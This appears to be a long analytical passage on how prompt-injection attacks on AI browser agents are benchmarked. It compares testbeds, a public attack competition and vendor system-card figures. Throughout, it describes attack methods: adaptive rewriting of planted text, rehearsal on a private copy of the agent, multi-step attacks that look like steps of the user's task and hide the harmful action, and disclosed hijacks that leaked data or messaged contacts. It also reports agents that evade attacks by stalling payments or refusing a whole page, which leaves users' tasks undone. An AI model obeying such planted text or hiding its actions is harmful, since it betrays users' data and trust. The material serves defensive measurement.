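The experiments therefore don't show whether Prismata would have stopped the attack that went from X to the attacker's page and on to WhatsApp. Prismata's design assumes that the user is on an honest site, which the attacker's page was not. Prismata might still have helped on WhatsApp, because it checks each new page the agent opens, and sending messages isn't part of signing up for a newsletter. Testing this would need at least two sites and a user signed in to the second.

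### The bare model and the product

Most benchmarks leave out both dangers and protections that a shipped browser has. Wang and colleagues point out that older web agents such as VisualWebArena were not built around a browser, whereas products such as Comet and Atlas put the assistant in a side panel of an ordinary browser that the user and the agent share. In a typical benchmark, the agent has an invented account on one copied site, with no mailbox, second tab or saved passwords. The researchers' software passes the agent's actions to the page without a shipped browser's confirmations or filters.

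| Test condition | In a shipped browser | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is already signed in to the target site | The user may not have an account or an open session | Generous |
| No signed-out mode | The agent may browse without the user's sessions | Generous |
| No confirmation requests | The agent may stop before a purchase or message | Generous |
| No page filters or blocked sites | Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks | Generous |
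| The secrets are in the task | The agent may never learn them | Generous |
| One site, one account | Mail, shopping and work accounts may all be open | Strict |
| No password manager | The agent may be able to open one | Strict |
| Fresh browser for each run | Chat memory may carry text from earlier pages | Strict |
| A fixed list of clicks and keystrokes | Claude for Chrome can also run code in a page | Strict |

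These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. Conditions that favor the attacker usually change how often an attack works, while conditions that restrict the attacker often rule out a whole kind of attack. For example, repeated runs on one copied site would never have revealed that a comment on X could be used to reach a WhatsApp contact list.

How well confirmation requests work also depends on the user. Let *c* be the chance that the browser asks before the harmful step and *a* the chance that the user approves. If the request changes nothing else, the attack's success rate is multiplied by 1 − *c*(1 − *a*). Suppose, as an invented example, that the benchmark rate is 20% and the browser asks in 90% of cases. The attack then succeeds 7.4% of the time against a user who approves 30% of harmful requests, and 18.2% of the time against one who approves 90%. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite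 earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice warnings and grow tired of permission requests, so a tester who counts every confirmation request as a prevented attack will underestimate the risk.

### What to record when testing a shipped browser

A report on a shipped browser should start with the version number and the test dates, because the model can change while the version number stays the same. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of ways to recognise AI browsing agents, covers seven of them and fixes the versions of the two open-source ones, at 0.9.2 for Browser Use and 0.2.23 for Skyvern, so a later researcher can install the same software. This is much harder for a commercial browser that updates itself. Google gave Gemini in Chrome the ability to type into pages while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still running their tests, so a correct description of that feature in early January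 was wrong by February.

The report should also list every site the test user was signed in to, including those the attack did not use. If an agent fails to reach WhatsApp because no session is open, that failure is not evidence that it resisted the attack. The mailbox should have its own entry because verification codes arrive there. The password manager should also have one, with a note on whether it was locked.

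Permission settings can determine whether an attack succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say they used each product's default model unless they state otherwise. They ran Atlas's Agent Mode in its "logged in" setting and turned on "Act without asking" in the Claude extension, so their results describe a fairly permissive set-up. A user who keeps the agent signed out or approves each plan may be safer.

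The settings don't show which confirmations appeared. In a separate demonstration with Claude for Chrome, an embedded page contained instructions for the agent to change the page around it. Claude ran code that did so, but only after the researchers answered "yes" to its request. A tester should therefore record each request, the step at which it appeared, what it told the user and how the user answered. A request that names the action and the site gives the user a fair chance to refuse, while a general request to continue may not. If the tester approved everything, the report should also count the runs in which a refusal would have prevented the harm.

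## How many tries the attacker gets, and what the attacker knows

An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what they can observe. An attacker who writes 500 drafts, watches how the agent reacts to each, and posts only the best is more likely to succeed than one who posts a single untested comment. Disclosures rarely include the number of drafts. Benchmarks usually set that number and what the attacker may see, but these limits vary widely between benchmarks.

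### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

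In each scenario, the participant wrote text for one marked place in something the agent was reading, such as an email, a code file or a web page. The organisers had already written the conversation up to that point. The agent then took a single turn, in which it could use several tools. In most scenarios, the participant won only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user.

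Eight of the scenarios resembled an AI browser, because the agent worked from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Their pages imitated booking systems and moderation dashboards, with the attacker's text in places such as sidebars and advertisements. Attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time in these scenarios, 4.8% against agents that call software tools and 2.5% against coding agents.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the screenshot scenarios alone, the rates for these two models were 1.1% and 16.2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

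These percentages depend on what the organisers counted as an attempt. Participants read the agent's reply before choosing whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and about 13% of those passed. The published rates divide successes by all attempts, submitted or not, so the overall rate is 3.2%.

Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They read the whole conversation before writing, saw which tools the agent had used, and knew the exact action they had to cause, such as which email to mark as read. Dziemian and colleagues call this more permissive than real conditions, so they describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

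This description is right about the attacker's knowledge, but other parts of the design lower the rate. The rate averages skilled participants with beginners and excludes attacks that the agent's answer revealed. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, and the final answer met the judges' conditions in fewer than half of those cases. A user whose agent deletes a project loses it even if the agent reports the deletion. A skilled attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could therefore succeed against Opus 4.5 more than 0.5% of the time, even with the same text box and single turn.

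### One try and many tries

Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for all 13 models, so the participants as a group did not run out of working attacks. For a few models, successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* tries produce *kp* successes on average, which is a straight line. But an attacker usually needs only one success. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

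1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 0.5% a try, this gives about 5% for 10 tries, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000.

The competition's tries were not independent, partly because a text that has worked once is much more likely to work again. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of winning texts on the models those texts had beaten. Many failed the second time, but at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. A winning text therefore had roughly an even chance of working again on Opus 4.5, rather than one in 200.

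Participants also reused successful attacks. One participant made small changes to a single template to produce 63 winning texts, which succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so each variant counted as a separate success.

Failures were also correlated. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If they had spread those attempts evenly, about 324 per scenario, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. The uneven spread of attempts may explain part of the difference, but the model probably also resisted some requests far better than others.

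Suppose the success rate is 5% per try in one scenario out of ten and zero in the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but at least one of 100 tries on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds only about 10% of the time, not the 39% that the formula gives. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak and can choose it succeeds within 100 tries more than 99% of the time.

### Rehearsals, repeated tries and many readers

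"Many tries" can mean that an attacker tests drafts in private, that one victim's agent reads several planted texts, or that many people's agents read the same text.

An attacker can rehearse by installing the browser, opening test accounts and running drafts until one works. The victim sees none of the failures. The attacker is limited by time, by the cost of running the agent, and by whether the maker notices and closes the account. In this case the formula gives the chance of finding a working text, and the risk to the victim then depends on how reliable that text is. With the competition's figures, 1,000 independent drafts at the headline success rate of 0.5% would almost certainly produce a text that works, and that text would then succeed about half the time in the same scenario. It would probably succeed less often in someone else's browser, because participants wrote for a conversation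 they had already read.

Repeated tries on one victim are harder to arrange. The attacker can post several comments in a thread or send several invitations, but the victim's agent has to read each one, and each gives a spam filter or the victim another chance to notice. The tries all involve the same user, browser and permissions, so if one fails because the agent can't open the mailbox, the rest will fail too. The attacker also learns very little. If a try works, the stolen data arrives, but if nothing arrives, the agent may have refused, the user may have declined a confirmation request, or nobody may have opened the message.

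An attacker can post one text that many people's agents read, with no further effort after posting it. Each person whose agent reads the text counts as one try, and the relevant probability is that text's success rate, not the average across a competition's drafts.

A disclosure normally shows the result of an attack that was rehearsed in advance. It does not show how well the injected text works over repeated tries on one victim, or across many users with different accounts and settings.

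In a benchmark with pre-written texts, such as WASP, each case gets one try, so the success rate is the share of cases in which the attack worked. In a benchmark where the attacker revises the text, each try is a draft, usually tested on the same agent and task used for the final score. A success rate within 15 tries is therefore the chance that the attacker finds a working text in 15 drafts, not the chance that a user is compromised after visiting 15 hostile pages.

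### What the test attackers could do

Syros and colleagues give their attacker the most detailed feedback. MUZZLE records the traffic between the agent and its language model, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts. After each run, a judging model determines whether the agent adopted the attacker's goal and whether it achieved that goal. If the attack failed, MUZZLE examines the record and either rewrites the injected text or moves it. The attacker needs to intercept traffic only while rehearsing, not when planting the finished text.

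*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two kinds of automated attacker. GCG has the model's weights and uses them to calculate which word fragments to change. TAP only sends text to the agent and reads what comes back. In TAP, an attacking language model writes drafts, another model scores them from 1 to 10, and the search continues from the promising ones. After each try, the attacking model receives the score and the agent's full reply and tool calls.

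TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GCG succeeded in 24.1%. GCG's full access to the model therefore helped the attacker less than TAP's readable feedback. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG being unstable when given a reasonable amount of computing time, so it might do better with more.

Knowing the user's exact task did not help these attackers much either. Texts they tuned on a set of typical tasks did as well as, or better than, texts tuned on the actual task. But in WASP, success fell sharply when the planted text no longer mentioned the user's task. WASP's general text was written once, while Hofer and colleagues' attackers could revise theirs, so tuning on typical tasks may largely make up for not knowing the real one.

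Hofer and colleagues report that TAP succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, and 30% of the time when it had four independent attempts. The formula gives about 19% for four tries at 5%, and the total couldn't exceed 20%, which is four times 5%, however the tries were related. The two percentages must come from different runs or count success differently, so neither can be used to check the other.

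In *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets one try, with up to eleven chances to choose the moment. The researchers train a small web agent inside a simulation, in which a language model predicts the page that follows each action. The attacker is another model, called at most eleven times. After each of the agent's actions, it sees the page and the action and decides whether to wait or plant its text. Once it chooses to plant the text, it gets no more calls.

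With this budget, the results depended heavily on which model was attacking. Before training, the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks when there was no attack, 48.1% against attackers trained from the same small model, and 23.0% against Kimi-K3, a much larger model. Training against attacks raised these figures to 81.3%, 57.5% and 30.7%. The attacker's aim was to make the user's task fail, and the researchers did not check that each task was still possible after the attack text appeared. The simulation can also drop a button the agent needs, so some of the failed tasks may have been impossible to complete.

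| Test | Number of tries | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| WASP | One pre-written text per case | Nothing |
| Gray Swan competition | About 585 per participant on average | The conversation beforehand and the agent's reply after each try |
| TAP, in Hofer and colleagues' tests | Repeated rewriting along several branches | A score, the agent's full reply and its tool calls |
| MUZZLE | Rewriting or moving the text after failed runs | The agent's actions and its reasoning |
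| AdvSim2Real | One text, with up to eleven chances to plant it | The page and the agent's action at each step |

### Which advantages a real attacker has

A real attacker can easily rehearse in the same way. AI browsers are consumer products, so anybody can install one, test drafts on it and read its replies. The attacker can also copy TAP's scoring, since any capable language model can judge whether a reply shows the agent starting to comply. WASP's use of pre-written texts is therefore a strict and rather artificial assumption, because it rules out this easy testing.

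The agent's reasoning is harder to obtain. Syros and colleagues argue that their method also works for commercial agents, because the computer's owner can read the requests to the model and its responses as they cross the network. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies don't usually show users a model's raw reasoning, so a commercial browser may receive only the next action and a short summary. MUZZLE's attacker is realistic for open-source agent software, where the user chooses the model and sees everything it returns, but probably sees more than a real attacker could with a product such as Comet.

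A page owner could match AdvSim2Real's timing, because a script on the page can follow the agent's clicks and change the page in response. An attacker who only posted a comment before the agent's visit can't do this.

The competition's attacker knew the exact conversation, which hardly any real attacker does. How much this matters depends on the goal. An attacker has to know which email to target to mark a particular one as read, but not to send whatever message is at the top of the inbox. When the user clicks a summary button, the attacker can also predict the request without seeing the conversation.

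A real attacker also needs access to the model behind the browser, or to one at least as hard to attack. Texts that Hofer and colleagues tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. In the competition reruns, none of the texts that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but the 44 texts that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models, at rates from 44% to 81%. A benchmark that tests a strong model with attacks developed on a weak one will therefore make the strong model look safer than it is.

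Nikolić and colleagues assume that whenever the attacker's text enters a model's input, the attacker controls everything the model produces, so they don't need to count tries. This is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since about 97% of the competition's attempts failed, but it is useful for designing a defence. A defence that works under this assumption doesn't get weaker as the attacker makes more tries. Their own defence hides comments, reviews and other untrusted parts of the page from the agent. To get information from those parts, the agent queries a separate model, which can answer only in a restricted form such as a number, a date or yes or no. Because the planted text never reaches the agent, rewriting it doesn't help the attacker control what the agent does. Hostile text could still cause a wrong answer, and the defence relies on the site's owner being honest.

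### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish some attack rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also reports that, among its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

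With zero successes in 129 scenarios, up to 2.3% of the situations that matter could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios are a random sample of those situations. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and a real attacker would look for the ones it left out.

The result also depends on how many tries the attacker had and how the company counted them. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. The 1.4% average could mean that attacks often succeeded in a few environments, or that the attacker found one working text in nearly every environment. The second case would be much worse for users, because an attacker needs only one working text.

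Anthropic also publishes rates by number of attempts, but the latest come from general tests of agents, not just browsers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives earlier results from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports on the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card, which covers an agent operating a graphical interface. The last column below shows the rate the formula would predict from the single-try rate if the tries were independent.

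| Model and test | One try | More tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 tries | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% at 100 tries | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 tries | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 tries | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 tries | 3.0% |

The measured rate is below what the formula gives in every row, and the gap is much wider at 100 and 200 tries than at 10 or 15. This would happen if some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, as in the competition. With enough tries, the rate approaches the share of scenarios in which the model can be beaten at all. Safeguards lowered the 200-try figure for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been small. In a coding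 environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards.

Other companies' models had much higher attack success rates on the benchmark in the Opus 5 card. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier takes these figures from Anthropic's card, so they come from a competitor of Meta and OpenAI. Gray Swan built the benchmark, which makes the comparison more credible than if Anthropic had written the test.

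In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but also that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

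## From the first wrong step to real damage

Papers quote WASP's results either as 16% to 86%, the rate at which agents were diverted, or as 0% to 17%, the rate at which they finished the attack. Both ranges come from the same runs. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of deceptive web content, cites only the higher range and calls it "attack success rates", so its readers can't tell that most of the diverted agents never finished the attack.

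### What tests count as success

A printed phrase is the easiest result to check. One test in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist planted instructions, gives each instruction a "witness word". The word almost always appears in the reply if the model followed the instruction and almost never otherwise, so a program only has to search for it. This is a good measure of whether the model obeyed, but printing the word does no damage.

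Other tests count an action, such as a click on a planted link or button in TRAP. For agents that call software tools, the equivalent is a tool call, and testers can be more or less strict about its details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) applies two rules to AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, office work, travel and Slack messages. The strict rule requires the agent to carry out the attacker's goal with the right details, while the relaxed rule also accepts attempts with wrong or missing details. A payment to a mistyped account number would count only under the relaxed rule.

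The most demanding tests check the results of an attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of command-line agents, a language model judged that 19.6% of attacks had influenced what the agent did or decided, while programs found physical evidence, such as changed files or requests to the attacker's server, in 15.4%.

Testers can also add conditions for counting an attack as successful. Gray Swan's competition usually required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user. *SIR* (2026) uses the term "joint success" for runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task. Users are less likely to notice such an attack, but that may not matter to an attacker who has already deleted a project. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use websites and a desktop computer together, runs each attack three times. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30.5%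 when attacks had to work in at least two runs and 21.2% when they had to work in all three.

The kind of goal also affects the score. Chen and colleagues separated goals that only change the agent's answer from goals that change something in an application. Their automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

| Agent | Goals that change the answer | Goals that change an application |
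|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Sonnet 5's rate is 33 points lower on the other goals than on goals that change the answer. On goals that change the answer, GPT-5.5's rate is 41 points higher than Sonnet 5's, so the definition of success matters nearly as much as the model. The overall score also depends on the mix of goals. Sonnet 5's was 30.7%, which implies that about 70% of the tasks had answer goals. With an even split, it would have been about 24%. A false answer doesn't empty a mailbox, but it can still do damage, for example by giving the user a fraudster's phone number.

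### Engagement and completion in ANGLER

Huang and colleagues recorded the first wrong step and the finished attack in the same runs. Their benchmark, REEF, has nine websites that imitate services such as GitHub, Slack, Walmart and YouTube. It has 326 attacker goals, including sending a message, changing an account setting and making a purchase. About a third of the goals need at least ten actions.

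Four of the five attack types put text on the page: in its ordinary content, in a pop-up, in a banner beside the task, or in an advertisement. These attacks have two phases: a planted button or link is meant to lead the agent to another page, where more text is meant to make it finish the attacker's task. The fifth type, direct injection, adds the attacker's instruction to the user's request.

ANGLER is the automated attacker that works on this benchmark.

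1. It first tries the possible pairings of user tasks and attack types, and records how far the agent got in each run.
2. It picks an earlier attack to improve. Once it has enough results, it favours near misses, in which the agent made the attacker's change but the change was gone by the end of the run.
3. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, revises the part that failed. If the agent never saw the text, the model changes its placement or timing. If the agent saw the button but didn't click, the model changes the button, and if the agent clicked but didn't finish, the model changes the second page.
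4. A selection program chooses the most promising version for the next run.

Three programs then check the website's records. One tests whether the agent completed the user's task, one whether the attacker's change is present at the end, and one whether a change made earlier has disappeared. No language model judges the result. The eight agents used the same software, each with a different model, and each had 100 runs on each site.

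| Attack type | Engagement | Completion | Completion divided by engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 52.4% | 17.1% | 0.33 |
| Banner or notice | 47.0% | 17.8% | 0.38 |
| Advertisement | 34.6% | 13.9% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary page content | 25.8% | 15.9% | 0.62 |
| Direct injection | Not applicable | 31.5% | Not applicable |

The last column only approximates P(C | G), because an agent can reach the attacker's goal without clicking the planted button. In ordinary page content, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the button but still completed 2.2% of the attacks. For pop-ups and banners, where the gap is widest, roughly one in three engagements led to a completed attack.

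Long goals seem to widen the gap between engagement and completion. On the Skyscanner and Walmart copies, 73 of the 80 attacker goals need ten or more actions. Averaged over the eight agents in Huang and colleagues' results, the engagement rate on these two sites was about 42%, close to the overall 43.5%, but the completion rate was about 13%, compared with 22% on the other seven sites. Other factors also matter, since the completion rate was also low (14%) on the Headspace copy, where most goals are shorter.

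Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker in tests with Qwen3-VL. Engagement stayed at about 40%, while completion fell from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%. They conclude that adaptation mostly helps after the first click. However, when they repeated the full attack twice, completion was 12.1% and 11.0%, so the drop could be due to chance.

The newest models rarely took the first wrong step. The engagement rate was 4.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o and 69.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But under direct injection, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the attacker's goal in 32.5% of runs. The figure for Sonnet 5.5 is 32.9% in the paper's discussion and 39.8% in its results table. Direct injection accounts for nearly all of the overall scores, 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.2% for Sonnet 5.5, because no attack through the page succeeded against either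 model more than 2.3% of the time.

An attacker who can only post comments can't use direct injection, but CometJacking and Koi Security's attack on the Claude extension both worked in a similar way to it. The higher rates for direct injection are therefore a reasonable warning about browsers with flaws that allow such attacks.

### Security through incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues attributed the gap in WASP to the agents' lack of skill and called it "security through incompetence". They hand-labelled a GPT-4o agent's actions for all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. Sometimes it later returned to the user's task, and often it got confused and clicked on something irrelevant while still pursuing the attack in its written reasoning. WASP's agents also completed only 2% to 21% of a set of normal tasks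 on the same two sites.

Evtimov and colleagues suspect that most realistic attacks are hard to finish because they need several correct steps in a row. If an agent gets each step right with independent probability *s* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes *k* steps with probability *s*ᵏ. For ten steps, this is about 11% at *s* = 0.8 and 82% at *s* = 0.98. A modest improvement in reliability at each step could therefore turn an agent that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does, even if it obeys planted text no more often than before.

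Some later results fit this prediction. Across the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, attacks tended to succeed more often against those that worked longer on ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.5). The correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, which is too weak to mean much with 19 models. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robot arms, found that success across all its attacks on GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% to 94% when the model had more time to reason. But that total includes attacks in which the user asks for something harmful. For planted instructions alone, the rate stayed between 82% and 91% across the study's five settings, so the study doesn't show that extra reasoning helps an agent finish a hijacked task.

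### Attacks in several steps

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out longer attacks. It spreads an attack over several steps and makes each one look like part of the user's task. In a rehearsal phase, the attacker sees the agent's actions and its reasons for refusing, and uses them to revise the attack. In the live phase, the attacker reuses what worked but can no longer see the agent's actions or reasons.

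Most of the tests ran on OpenClaw in an isolated environment with simulated websites, mail and databases. The 576 cases cover 80 user tasks and 30 attacker goals. Rong and colleagues counted a success only when the system's records, or a server standing in for the attacker's, showed that the goal had been reached. They allowed up to three attempts per attack.

| Model | Single planted instruction | MUZZLE | Conartist | Conartist, web browsing cases only |
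|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 17.7% | 32.1% | 10 of 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 11.3% | 22.9% | 9 of 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 0 of 56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.6% | 17.2% | 2 of 56 |

All four models would have scored perfectly on a test that used only single instructions. The agents also finished the user's task in 87% to 92% of Conartist's runs, so most users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

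Rong and colleagues also used 24 cases on RedTeamCUA's copy of Reddit, where agents work through the screen as a person would. Conartist succeeded in 16 of them against Qwen3.5-Plus, and MUZZLE in nine. Conartist's 66.7% success rate is the highest in the paper, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 82%. Attacks succeeded in four of the 24 cases against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the fifth model.

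These results depend heavily on feedback. When the researchers stopped the attacker from learning from the agent's security checks, the OpenClaw success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.1%. An attacker can get much of this feedback by testing attacks on their own copy of the agent. But Conartist can also change the planted content while the agent is working. That is easy for an attacker who owns the page and harder for one who left a comment on it earlier.

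Attacks succeeded much less often in the live phase. The rate was 3.65% when Rong and colleagues changed the goal of the user's task and 2.78% when they assigned tasks at random. The attacker lost both the feedback and the knowledge of the task in this phase, so the experiment can't show how much each loss lowered the rate. These low figures are probably the better guide for a comment that any visitor's agent might read. The headline rates are more relevant when the attacker can predict the request, as with a summary button.

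### Are newer agents safer or more dangerous?

Lack of skill was probably a large part of why agents failed to complete attacks in 2025, but it doesn't explain the 2026 results well. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 completed about a third of the attacks that arrived in the user's request and almost none of those that arrived through the page, though both kinds draw on the same list of goals. The two models evidently had the skill to achieve many of these goals, so they must have completed so few page attacks mainly because they ignored the planted text.

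Chen and colleagues' results support this reading. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 show the widest gaps between changing an answer and changing an application, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, both released in 2025, show almost none. If lack of skill protected applications, the weaker models should show the widest gaps. The stronger models seem to be more careful about actions than about answers.

An agent can also score well by not acting. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but it had often put off payments with incomplete details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. A browser that encourages its agent to work without interrupting the user could accidentally remove the same protection.

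A more skilled agent is more likely to complete an attack that it fails to resist. Suppose, as an invented example, that an older agent starts 75% of the attacks it reads and finishes 20% of those, so 15% succeed. A newer agent starts 4% and finishes 90% of those, so 3.6% succeed. The newer agent is safer, but if an attacker finds a text that makes it start 40% of the time, 36% of attempts succeed. With the older agent, even a text that made it start every time would succeed in only 20% of attempts. Conartist shows that attackers can search for such texts, and that models which ignore blunt instructions may still follow better ones.

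### Counting the first step

A test that counts a first click or a diversion as harm sets a low bar for attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which tests a defence on WASP, counts an attack as successful if the agent is diverted, even if it never reaches the attacker's goal. The paper describes this as erring on the side of caution. By this rule, attacks on the undefended agents succeeded in 36% to 61% of cases on the forum and 15% to 29% on GitLab. The rule makes sense for a defence that should stop the agent at its first wrong step, but the percentages are a poor guide to how many users would lose a project. For one of the attacker goals in MUZZLE, Syros and colleagues report that all five runs were partly compromised but none reached the goal, so the success rate is 100% or zero depending on whether partial compromise counts.

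But counting only finished attacks can understate the risk, because a diverted agent may land on a page the attacker owns, where the attacker can try again with new text. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the comment on X only sent the agent to another page, which supplied the instructions for WhatsApp. A benchmark that checked only X for damage would have found none. REEF includes a second page, but its agents couldn't have followed that route because they can't leave the current website or open another tab.

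Step limits can also hide damage. On ordinary tasks, WASP's Claude agents sometimes wandered around the site until they ran out of steps. If a hijacked agent did the same, a test would record the attack as unfinished. With more steps, the agent might have found the right page, or it might have returned to the user's task. A tester could find out which by rerunning the unfinished attacks with a higher limit.

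ANGLER checks only the final state, so it also misses harm that happens along the way. It is fair to ignore a setting that the agent switches back, but not a message that somebody read before it disappeared. In two of Rong and colleagues' examples, the agent eventually recognised the attack or refused to continue, but only after opening the private records.

An attack can also do damage by preventing the agent from working. In Huang and colleagues' study, agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks without attacks and 44.4% when attacked by ANGLER. In Rong and colleagues' forum tests, a screening system in front of Sonnet 5.5 refused to continue when it found suspicious content in a screenshot, and the agent finished none of the users' tasks when the planted text was blunt. This result counts as good security when measured by attack success rate, but it also suggests that anyone who can post such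 text could stop the agent from using that page.

### Where the published attacks stopped

The main disclosures got much further than most benchmark runs.

| Disclosure | Last step shown | What was left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Brave, Comet and a Reddit comment | Comet posted the user's email address and login code | The attacker had to log in before the code expired |
| Brave, Fellou | Fellou sent the title of an email to Brave's site | Nothing, though the leak was small |
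| LayerX, CometJacking | Comet sent emails to LayerX's server | Nothing |
| LayerX, puzzle page | Six tools gave up credentials from a test file | The attacker had to use them |
| Koi Security, Claude extension | Koi Security obtained a Google access token | The attacker had to use it |
| Zenity, PleaseFix | Comet sent local files and, in the other attack, exposed saved passwords | The attacker had to use the passwords |
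| Zenity, Atlas and WhatsApp | Atlas messaged every contact | Further spread needed recipients with a vulnerable agent |
| Zenity, Atlas and Amazon | Atlas changed the address and filled the cart, and the researchers later got the order placed | Nothing |
| University of Washington, Atlas | Atlas sent one site's data to another | A convincing injection, which the study did not attempt for Atlas |

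In four of the nine rows, what remained was ordinary work for a criminal, such as using a stolen password. In three, nothing remained.

Failed attempts rarely become public, so these disclosures can't show how often an agent completes an attack it starts. The Amazon case is unusual because SecurityWeek reported where the first attempt failed. A test that checked only whether the agent placed an order would have recorded that attempt as harmless and missed the changed delivery address.

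## What a benchmark score says about a real browser

Suppose attacks on an AI browser succeeded in 10% of test runs. That rate could overstate the danger those attacks pose to real users, if the testers made them easy to carry out. The browser could still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

### The score as an upper bound

The maker's argument starts from the chance of a completed attack. Most tests guarantee exposure, so a score that counts completed attacks estimates P(C | E), the chance of completion once the agent has read the text. For a real user,

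P(C) = P(T) × P(E | T) × P(C | E)

The first two factors are each at most 1, so P(C) can't exceed the score. Testers also often give the attacker an open account, the user's exact request and many drafts, which tend to raise the score. Dziemian and colleagues call their competition results an upper bound partly for this reason. When Chen and colleagues replayed text from real pages unchanged, it succeeded in at most 4% of tasks, which also suggests that benchmark scores overstate the risk to a real browser.

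The bound covers the risk each time an agent reads the text, but the number of victims also depends on how many people's agents read it. The bound also applies only to the average of the tested cases, so a user may face a much higher risk in a scenario where the agent is easier to attack.

Better attack texts could succeed more often than a benchmark score from weak ones suggests. After an automated attacker revised Chen and colleagues' texts, attacks succeeded in 31% of tasks even against the most resistant agent.

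### The score as false assurance

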